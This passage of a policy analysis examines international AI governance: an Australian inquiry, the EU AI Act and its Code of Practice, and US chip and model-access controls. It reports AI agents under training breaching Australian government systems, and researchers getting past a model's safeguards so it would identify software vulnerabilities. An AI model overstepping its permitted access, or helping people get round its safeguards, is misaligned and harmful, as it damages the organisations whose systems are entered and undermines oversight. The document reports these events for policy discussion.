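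An Australian Senate inquiry led by the Greens asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, to appear in Canberra on 1 October. Neither went. OpenAI and a person familiar with Anthropic's decision both said the invitation had come too late. OpenAI instead sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a separate joint parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. That committee had not asked for either chief executive, according to Stan (2026), in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI*.

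The Australian Senate can require people to attend and produce documents, and can punish refusal as contempt, though the Parliament of Australia's guide to Senate practice says that it seldom does. But it can't compel executives who are outside the country, as the Russian technology site iXBT pointed out. Altman therefore risked little more than bad publicity, and Kwon came to Sydney because OpenAI chose to send him. A committee could presumably summon OpenAI's Australian staff, but they may know little about how the company trains its agents.

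The joint committee could report findings and recommendations to Parliament, as Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook* explains, but it could not order OpenAI to change anything either. Its report was due by 30 November.

The committee did get some useful answers at the hearing. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon apologised and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he also said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, which had let it report another breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. The committee had to take most of this on trust. The detailed record of the nine-day delay came from Australian government files that a senator had requested.

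Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome one. The law would give companies a reason to report quickly, but if Kwon is right that Australia might not have found the breach, it would still depend on companies to look for breaches and report them honestly.

The case also bears on Leicht's doubt that any single shock will make the middle powers take AI seriously. This one drew the Prime Minister's attention to AI as a danger. In August, before the news broke, JWS Research found that 44 per cent of Australians already saw AI as a risk and only 17 per cent as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). More shocks like this one might make governments less willing to adopt AI, which is the opposite of what Leicht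 and Ball recommend.

### The standing of the Global Majority

Australia, a rich American ally, received an apology in person, but the argument from representation is mostly about countries with less influence. Okolo and Raji's *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reviews where these countries stand, using national strategies, draft laws, treaties, standards and summits from each region up to mid-2025. It limits the Global Majority to countries that have experienced social and economic marginalisation, and it includes China. By that definition, a focus on the United States and China already covers one Global Majority country, though it is the one that least needs more representation.

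They find that companies in a few countries set standards that others have to follow, while Western governments lead in designing the rules. Countries that had no part in writing the EU's rules come under pressure to conform to them, even when they lack the staff to enforce them. Many also lack the basics needed to build or study AI. Only 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67 per cent worldwide.

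Analysis limited to American and Chinese policy would miss a good deal of AI policymaking elsewhere. About 13 African countries had AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025. The African Union adopted a continental strategy in 2024, and 49 of its 55 members endorsed a declaration on AI at a summit in Rwanda in April 2025. Nigeria, Kenya, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Peru all had AI bills before their legislatures.

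The chapter is descriptive, so it can show who attended, signed or drafted something but not who changed the result. It also treats the Global Majority as more uniform than its own evidence suggests. Nine of the countries it counts either belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, or have adopted the OECD's AI principles without being members. Eight of the nine are in Latin America, and the other is Egypt.

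### Who negotiated, and who signed

The same regional pattern appears in the Council of Europe's AI convention of 2024, which Okolo and Raji describe as the first binding international agreement on AI governance. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and it let some non-members take part in the negotiations. Schwab and colleagues count eleven: Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru, Uruguay and six high-income OECD countries. No country from Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia took part. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee as observers in 2025, after it had finished the text.

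As of July 2025, none of the five Latin American countries that negotiated the convention had signed it, and neither had any other Global Majority country. They could still sign, since eight countries outside Europe signed the Council's earlier convention on data protection. But the record so far is a reason not to equate taking part in negotiations with having influence, or even with agreeing with the result.

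India hosted a much broader gathering in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the series of global AI summits held in a Global Majority country. Its aims were to include more people in AI governance and promote cooperation among developing countries. More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration endorsing international cooperation and a role for companies, researchers and civil society alongside governments.

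Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* finds that the summit gave researchers and campaigners from these countries more ways to take part, but not yet meaningful influence over decisions. Lillian Nalwoga, writing for the African policy group CIPESA, was more critical, finding that the summit had largely sidelined African campaigners, academics and business leaders. Both could be right if the new opportunities went mostly to people from outside Africa.

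Every country can join the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to meet for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. But the Dialogue is not a regulatory body, as Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) explains, and the binding convention had no African negotiators.

Okolo also sees answers outside global forums. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), an interview published around the time of the New Delhi summit, she warns against partnerships with large technology companies and recommends that Global Majority countries learn more from each other. That would give them better policies at home whether or not they were invited to negotiate.

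### Whether exclusion is unfair or produces worse rules

Complaints about exclusion often combine two claims that need different evidence. The first is that it is unjust to make rules for people who have no say in them. If this is true, it is true even when the rules are excellent, so showing that a treaty written by two governments saved lives in Ghana would not refute it.

The other claim, an empirical one, is that excluding people makes the rules worse. The most plausible reason is that outsiders know about problems insiders don't see. The African Union's strategy, for example, has a separate category for environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies. Okolo and Raji connect this category with the damage foreign companies did through mining in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sorts AI systems by how risky their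 use is.

Suppose a developer tests whether its model refuses to help with weapons, but only in English and Chinese. If the model answers the same questions in Hausa, that flaw would endanger people everywhere, and a Nigerian tester could find it in an afternoon.

None of this shows that wider participation improves rules overall, and more negotiators can also mean slower or vaguer agreements. A proper test, which Okolo and Raji do not attempt, would compare rules that different groups of countries wrote on the same subject, or trace which clauses in a treaty came from which delegation. The Council of Europe's negotiations would be a good case for this because five Latin American countries took part and no African countries did.

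### The reply from the two-country side

Supporters of concentrating on the United States and China can accept that AI affects everyone but argue that being affected by it doesn't give a country influence over it. Good rules in the countries that build AI might protect people everywhere, so an hour spent improving those rules could help billions, while an hour on Australian incident reporting helps 27 million. Leicht accepts part of this argument in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, where he writes that policy made where companies develop AI has "outsized leverage over the entire world" and that low-income countries seem set to have particularly little leverage.

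The reply is strongest when the harm comes from the model itself. An American law requiring OpenAI to contain its agents during training and tell foreign victims promptly could have done more than any Australian law to protect Australia and the other organisations whose systems the agents entered.

The reply is much weaker on jobs and taxes. A perfectly safe model would still replace customer service agents, and Congress has no obvious reason to make up another country's lost tax revenue. Whether those workers get support depends on their own government's tax and welfare systems and its use of AI, which it can influence even if it has no influence over the model. The reply is partly right about dependence and obstruction, because generous American terms could remove the motive to turn to China or to hold up ASML's machines. But American officials would need to know what the other governments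 wanted.

Even if the United States and China make good rules for AI, countries that had no say in them can still object that their exclusion is unjust. But that objection doesn't by itself determine which countries an analyst should study. Someone who wanted Ghana to have a vote, for example, might do best to study how the US government decides whom to consult.

People who favour concentrating on the two countries have a harder time dismissing the claim that exclusion makes rules worse, because their reply assumes that the rules will be good for everyone. That assumption is reasonable for a rule against helping people make a pandemic virus, since such a virus threatens every country. It is less safe for rules about which languages developers test, or where they put data centres that need a lot of water.

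## Does law made elsewhere change what frontier developers do?

Much of the disagreement about studying other countries is about whether any law passed outside the United States and China has made a frontier developer train, test or release a model differently. The EU's AI Act is the best test, because it places binding duties on the companies that build the models and lets the EU fine them. Showing that a company has changed a model because of the EU's rules is much harder than showing that it has signed up to them, cited them or complained about them.

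### How the Brussels effect works

Companies apply EU rules worldwide when that is cheaper than treating Europe separately. The usual example is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) reports that companies such as Apple and Google adopted GDPR standards globally, and that the law inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

Frontier models meet some of Anu Bradford's conditions for the effect better than others.

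The EU has 450 million consumers, and a developer that sells subscriptions and business services there would lose a lot of money by leaving. But a developer that kept its best model for its own research would have no European sales of that model to lose, so control over market access would give the EU little influence over that model.

The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, so it needs staff who can tell a good safety test from a poor one. In a 2025 article summarised by Schwab and colleagues, M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program considers the Office under-resourced and warns that developers may end up leading the implementation of rules meant for them. Outside help is also scarce because few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models.

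Strictness matters because a company that meets the toughest rules should also meet everyone else's. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and applies its heaviest duties, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), so the EU covers more models. But the two laws define the harms differently, so a company that complies with one may have to do more to comply with the other. Crum adds that the AI Act is mostly procedural and leaves much open, which gives companies and other governments a less definite standard to adopt.

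Leaving Europe doesn't help a company much, because the Act applies to what it sells there, wherever it is based. A lab that moved from Paris to Texas would have the same duties if it kept its European customers. It could avoid those duties only by giving up these customers, or delay them by releasing its models in Europe later.

Whether a model is costly to split by market is the most disputed condition, and the answer depends on what the rule requires.

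### An invented example

Suppose a firm earns $2 billion a year in the EU and faces a new EU rule. It can comply worldwide, comply only there, or leave the EU market. The table shows its yearly costs under three versions of the rule. All figures are illustrative.

| What the rule requires | Comply worldwide | Comply only in the EU | Leave the EU | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model | $40m | $120m | $2bn | Comply worldwide |
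| Paperwork | $40m | $5m | $2bn | Comply only in the EU |
| A month's wait before release | $3bn | $167m | $2bn | Comply only in the EU |

If a European rule requires changes to the model, offering a separate European version means training and maintaining a second model, so the firm changes the model for everyone, an outcome known as the Brussels effect.

If the rule requires only paperwork, the firm can sell the same model everywhere and send the documents to EU regulators. Giving the documents to every customer and regulator would be riskier for the firm, perhaps because they reveal trade secrets or help people who want to sue.

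Waiting a month to release worldwide would give rivals a month's gain on the firm, which I have assumed would cost it $3 billion. Waiting only in Europe would cost it one month of its European revenue. So even a strict safety rule in a large market can fail to change anything outside Europe. Fierce competition makes this more likely because it raises the cost of a worldwide delay.

The firm never leaves the EU in this example. A threat to leave is credible only if every way of complying costs more than the firm's whole European business is worth.

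### What the EU requires of developers

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) predicted that these duties would offer useful lessons for other governments, even as many of those governments moved away from binding AI rules.

The duties come in two tiers. Nearly every provider has to meet requirements on transparency and copyright, with some exceptions for open-source models. It must, for example, give information to companies that build products on its model. Providers of models with systemic risk must also:

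- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities;
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can argue that the model is an exception and doesn't pose systemic risk. The provider can also evaluate the model itself. Even the EU, which has the most demanding rules of the jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues mapped, doesn't require a third party to take part.

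The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. According to interface's policy brief *From Code to Compliance*, thirteen scientists led the drafting over eleven months, and more than 1,000 participants contributed. The Code's safety chapter covers risks including major accidents, loss of control, and help with biological or nuclear weapons. It calls for developers to produce a safety framework, evaluate models before release, and report on each one. It also requires protection against insiders and against unauthorised access to a model's parameters.

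The Code is voluntary, and the Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026 package of amendments, removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid across the EU. The most detailed rules for frontier developers therefore bind only the companies that sign the Code, although the Act's broader duties bind everyone who sells in the EU. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but only official technical standards can give them a formal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for general-purpose models.

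After the Code came out, the law firm RPC reported in *Navigating the AI Act* that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon had signed it or signalled that they would. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still had to comply with the Act, but by refusing, it gave up the easiest way to show that it was complying.

Signatures are weak evidence that companies have changed their behaviour. A company that already tests its models for dangerous capabilities can sign a promise to do so with little extra effort, and the companies that would have to change the most have the most reason to refuse.

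### Whether a company can comply only in Europe

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, argued in an April 2026 article that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the full paperwork only for Europe. As Schwab and colleagues summarise it, he contrasts this with the GDPR, which required companies to rebuild the systems that collected and stored personal data. They then had no economic reason to keep a weaker system for other countries.

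Iradukunda argues, against Christoph, that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself and therefore spread worldwide. The two disagree only in part. Iradukunda's claim is limited to signatories, and Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because rules about reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself. He thinks EU requirements could then shape practice, but only if the EU specifies them early enough.

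Some measures that apply to a model are much easier to confine to Europe than others, so neither position fully settles the matter. Security is among the hardest to confine. A thief who copies a model's parameters from a server in Oregon has the same model as one who copies them from Dublin, so protecting only the European copy would be pointless. Training data is also hard to split, because a developer that removed dangerous biology papers only for Europe would have to train a second model.

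A developer that tests its model to comply with one jurisdiction's law learns about every copy of the model, but it doesn't have to act on the results in the same way everywhere. If it finds that the model can help someone make a nerve agent, that is true of the American copy too. If it responds by adding a filter that blocks certain answers, it can turn the filter on or off according to the user's country. It can also send incident reports only to EU regulators.

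The EU is most likely to affect frontier development worldwide through duties on security, training data and testing, and least likely to do so through duties on reports and filters. Even a duty that a company can't limit to its EU operations changes nothing if the company would have done the same thing anyway.

Documents can still spread if separate versions become too expensive. In the paperwork example, a single European package costs $5 million. If nine governments each wanted their own, the firm would pay $45 million, so one worldwide package at $40 million would be cheaper, provided that all nine accepted it. Christoph (2026) made roughly this argument in February in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*. He wanted the AI Office to publish a common template, before its enforcement powers began, for reporting which version of a model the evaluators tested, what access they had, which methods they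 used and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide whether the test was good enough without repeating it.

Christoph's proposal would give many governments better information cheaply. It wouldn't by itself make any model safer, since the regulator in Tokyo might read the report and have no power to act on it. He expects it to work best in countries that import AI. Governments that want their own AI industry may prefer a domestic system, even a more expensive one, because running it builds local expertise.

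### The AI Office's powers and American pressure

The EU's duties on developers applied for a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents from developers, commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, May 2026). It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

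How much these powers matter depends on whether companies expect the Office to use them. Suppose the firm in the example has a worldwide turnover of $50 billion, so its maximum fine is $1.5 billion, and complying costs $40 million. If the firm thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of paying the maximum, the expected fine is $150 million, so it complies. If it puts the chance below about 2.7 per cent, breaking the rule is cheaper than complying. Doubling the chance of enforcement would have the same effect on the firm's decision as doubling the fine. The calculation leaves out the risk of having to withdraw the model, which could cost more than the fine.

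The American government has tried to make European enforcement less likely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked tariff relief to changes in the EU's digital rules, according to World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has an explicit mission to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", according to interface, so the body best placed to exchange technical findings with the AI Office is also instructed to resist the Office.

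The EU postponed important parts of its AI Act, but American pressure may not be the main reason. European companies and politicians had also asked for a delay. The new Commission had promised to simplify regulation and make Europe more competitive, according to *The Washington Effect*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank. World Commerce Review concludes that public sources can't show how much of the delay was due to outside pressure and how much to genuine difficulties with implementation.

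The EU postponed mainly the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and became enforceable in August 2026. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* describes the latter date as a major milestone, since it also brought in transparency duties, such as telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. The delays that Leicht cites as a sign of political fragility are therefore weaker evidence about frontier developers than about companies that use AI in Europe. Better evidence for his view is that the Commission lost its power to extend the Code, because that change concerns the developers.

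### Signs of influence on companies and governments

The most encouraging figures for supporters of the Brussels effect come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which analysed what almost 3,000 companies disclose about their use of AI. Nearly half of the companies that cite the AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU, and the United States is home to more of these than any other country, according to an opinion article, The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*

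These figures show that the Act has companies' attention, but not what the companies did about it. An American bank that lists the Act among its legal risks would count the same as one that had redesigned its systems. The figures also cover companies that use AI, very few of which train frontier models. The same article reports that some American firms responded to earlier EU technology laws by redesigning only their European services, as predicted in the paperwork row of the example.

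Other governments have been slow to copy the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had passed laws resembling it and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones. A Canadian expert has since told Schwab and colleagues that a general AI law is unlikely in Canada. Chile's government proposed a law closely modelled on the EU's, but universities, companies and civil society groups opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

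Governments that borrow from the Act mostly borrow the part that matters least to frontier developers. Schwab and colleagues found that other jurisdictions had adopted its category of high-risk uses, but none had adopted by name its category of general-purpose models. A country that copies only the rules for high-risk uses can regulate a hospital's diagnostic software without placing any duty on the company that trained the underlying model.

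The Act may also be a poor model to copy on its own. Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* checked it against nine kinds of malicious use and found that it covers only one extensively, surveillance and oppression by states. The gaps are partly deliberate, because other EU laws deal with cyberattacks and online manipulation. A country that copied the Act without those laws would copy the gaps too. For biological and chemical weapons, the Act relies on its general duties for models with systemic risk, which the Code sets out in detail. A government that wanted to affect frontier developers would therefore do better to start with the Code than with the Act's better-known list of prohibited uses.

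Crum expects a looser kind of influence, in which governments facing the same uncertain technology may try different rules, watch each other's results and copy selectively. The EU would learn from other governments as well as influence them. An analyst who only asked whether other countries had copied Brussels could miss it if, for example, the EU later adopted a test that British evaluators had developed.

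### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

An August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues gives the best picture of how much law outside the United States and China applies to general-purpose AI. Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched the official sources of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan, India, Peru, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. They found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and recorded each provision on systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions or the reporting of serious incidents. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

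Eighty-five of the provisions (22 per cent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of them, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea 8, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none.

Most of these binding provisions don't apply to frontier developers. Britain's twelve are all in laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on providers of general-purpose models. Brazil's include rules for courts adopting AI and for people who distribute synthetic election material. These laws may well protect people, but OpenAI could obey all of them without changing how it trains its models.

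Evaluation is the clearest case. The researchers found 136 provisions on it. Six are binding, and only four require anyone to carry out an evaluation or audit. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but the detailed findings include Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as a second such duty.

The paper doesn't resolve this contradiction, which may arise because the Korean law places its duties on "AI business operators", a category that includes both developers and companies that deploy AI. Also, none of the researchers read Korean well, so they relied on AI translation with additional checks. The safest conclusion is that one or two of the twenty jurisdictions have such a duty.

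Korea's strictest rules cover fewer models than the EU's rules on systemic risk. The Korean rules apply only to state-of-the-art models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and meet a test of severity. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside Korea's strictest class. Korea and the EU would have to agree on a common threshold before a developer could treat their rules as one.

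Some rules without legal force may still affect developers. A Japanese expert told researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan also sets requirements as a customer, and its 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires checks before release and again after a major model update. Only companies that want to sell to the Japanese government have to comply, but a frontier developer might change its testing to win a large enough contract. Britain relies on cooperation instead, and its AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit.

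The figures therefore measure law on paper, not its influence. They also favour the EU because the researchers, as they acknowledge, based their categories partly on the AI Act. The researchers selected the jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random, so the 22 per cent isn't an estimate for the rest of the world. They used an AI model to help extract about four-fifths of the records, although a researcher checked each one against the original text. These limits are unlikely to hide a large body of binding law aimed at frontier developers.

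If several of the bills pending in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria became law, and their requirements matched the EU's, developers would have more reason to adopt one set of practices everywhere.

### What would settle the matter

If a developer improved its safety testing after August 2025, EU law was not necessarily the cause. The company might have done so anyway as its models became more dangerous, or to satisfy a government institute or a large customer. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A new framework published that winter could be a response to California's law, the EU's or both.

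The EU and California set different thresholds, which could help separate the effects of their laws. Models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations are presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but are not frontier models under SB 53. If developers began to test these models much more thoroughly once the EU's duties applied, but did not do the same for similar models that they kept out of Europe, EU law would be the most likely cause. Meta refused to sign the Code, so its testing can also be compared with that of the companies that signed. If signatories changed their testing and Meta didn't, the Code might be the reason, although companies that sign may already care more about testing.

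An internal email in which a manager approved a new security measure because the AI Office required it would be more direct evidence than many corporate disclosures that mention the AI Act. If the AI Office's requests became public, their dates could also help show whether a company changed its model before or after the regulator asked.

The best test would be an EU order to fix a specific danger in a model. If the company released the same fix in Europe and the United States, EU law would have changed a frontier model for everyone. If American users kept the old version, the EU would have protected Europeans without changing what the company sold elsewhere. And if the company withdrew the model from Europe and kept developing it at home, the sceptics would have been right about the limits of the European market.

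## Who can cut off whom: chips, model access and open-weight models

A government can influence AI abroad by passing laws or by withholding something that others need. The United States can deny other countries chips and models, and a few other governments could deny American companies access to the machines, factories and materials needed to make chips. The effectiveness of such a threat depends on how soon the target would feel the loss, how long it would take to find or develop a substitute, and what it could withhold in return.

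### The June 2026 cut-off

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company thought a wide release was too risky. On 2 June it extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency was about to get access too.

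On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any other country, or to a foreigner anywhere, including in the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off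 both models for everyone.

The US government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor. It later found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. One of these models was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the US government had no power to withdraw.

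OpenAI faced restrictions too, though accounts differ on how formal they were. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) says the government barred a public release.

On 26 June the American government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the models went offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 30 June its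 foreign Mythos partners were still waiting for access, which the company was discussing with the government.

The American government needed only one letter to take a product away from users in every country within hours. It made no exception for allies, not even Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Official policy had given little warning. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary model reviews which said nothing in it created a mandatory licensing regime. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the cut-off "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped Washington wouldn't use this leverage.

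The order hurt the United States because it also cut off American customers. If developers learn to verify nationality, a future order could spare those customers, which would make it easier to issue and keep in place. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, which gives some idea of what such an order would look like.

### Chips and rented computing power

Washington has controlled chip exports for longer than model access. The Biden administration's diffusion framework, published in January 2025, set out the broadest controls. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and also controlled the parameters of advanced models, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It didn't formally rescind the framework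 until November 2026, as part of a new rule on remote access.

Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could generally rent them in a data centre abroad. The new rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence if a supplier knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule applies worldwide, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, and also covers companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes.

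That is a low limit for training a large model. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model. Data centres that share a workload count as one, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run between sites. It could apparently still rent smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected data centres to run finished models, so the rule restricts training more than use.

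The rule also applies to chips already abroad. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that data centres that were serving restricted customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and that foreign-made equipment with only a small American component is not exempt. Exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now also need licences, unless the user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. American officials consider diversion a particular risk in those five countries, according to The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

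A court might not uphold all of these restrictions. The Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also points to a split within the government over whether to issue the rule.

Even if the rule survives, much of its enforcement will happen in other countries. A data centre operator in Malaysia has to find out who owns its customers, and its American suppliers have to rely on those records. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Washington has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. To estimate how much computing power Chinese developers can get, an analyst needs to know what Malaysian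 and Singaporean officials actually check.

China can bargain over these controls in a way that most countries can't. In November 2025 the United States suspended a rule that extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (Hill, 2025) reports that the suspension was part of trade negotiations with Beijing. China had announced sweeping controls on rare-earth exports the month before, which it suspended in the same truce.

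### What other countries could withhold

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan each have suppliers that the American AI industry would struggle to replace. Their leverage differs mainly in how quickly a cut-off would hurt and how long the damage would last. The times below are rough judgements, because an embargo would prompt unpredictable emergency spending.

**Dutch lithography machines** would take longest to replace. ASML spent about two decades turning extreme ultraviolet lithography from a research programme into machines that factories used at scale, and a well-funded rival might still need ten years. But an embargo on new machines would take effect slowly, because machines already in factories would keep printing chips while they had parts and servicing. It would also be hard to aim at the United States, since many of the machines go to Taiwan and South Korea.

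Washington could retaliate by cutting off the light source that ASML's machines use, which is made in San Diego. American foreign direct product rules also cover some equipment that companies make abroad with American technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added to them. These rules let Washington forbid a Dutch company to sell to China, but they can't force it to sell to anyone. So far the Dutch government has mostly used its control over exports alongside the United States. The United States apparently tightened its own equipment controls in October 2023 to match recent Dutch and Japanese restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

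Losing **Taiwanese fabrication** would have an effect much sooner, because Nvidia and Google would run short of new chips within months if TSMC stopped supplying them. Samsung and Intel could take over some of the work, but they would have to adapt the chip designs to their own processes, and a new leading-edge factory takes several years to build. TSMC's factories in Arizona will gradually reduce the damage a stoppage in Taiwan could do.

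Taiwan is also the least likely of the four to use its leverage against Washington, because it depends on American weapons and hopes for American help if China attacks. A Chinese blockade is a more plausible cause of a halt in chip supplies than a Taiwanese embargo.

**South Korean memory** could be partly replaced by chips from Micron, an American company and the third leading maker. Micron couldn't quickly replace the output of both SK Hynix and Samsung, and new factories would take perhaps two or three years. But South Korea relies on American troops to deter North Korea, and its chipmakers need American permission to equip their factories in China.

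**Japanese materials** have been restricted before. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean companies used to make chips and displays. The companies found other suppliers and began making some of the materials at home, and chip production continued. Japan removed the restrictions in 2023. A complete ban on the hardest materials to replace would have hurt more, but the episode shows how restricting supplies can encourage customers to find alternatives. Japan, too, depends on the United States for its defence.

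An embargo would therefore be very risky for any of these governments. Losing two models for 18 days came nowhere near justifying that risk, but a permanent cut-off might. In February 2025, Leicht expected middle powers to need leverage beyond ordinary trade, because they might want near-frontier models to defend themselves just as other governments were restricting access for security reasons.

Brookings advises US allies against using their suppliers to apply pressure, and prefers making the mutual dependence visible so that each side has a reason for restraint. That seems wise in ordinary times, but the dependence restrains Washington only if American officials think an ally under enough pressure might cut off supplies.

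### How open-weight models weaken these controls

Once a developer has published a model's parameters, no government can recall every copy. A company that lost access to Fable 5 in June could run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers. Export controls on chips and machines are also somewhat less effective against published models, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Widespread use still takes a lot of chips, so the controls can limit how many people use a model even when they can't keep it out of a country.

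Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, and China's estimated lag behind the United States is somewhat longer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half months across dozens of tests. These figures cover different groups of models at different dates, so they don't show that the lag has grown.

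The lag in a particular skill can also be longer than the average lag. Mythos Preview reached its first users in April, and late in the year 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese model of equal ability "within months". China may therefore have been more than six and a half months behind at hacking.

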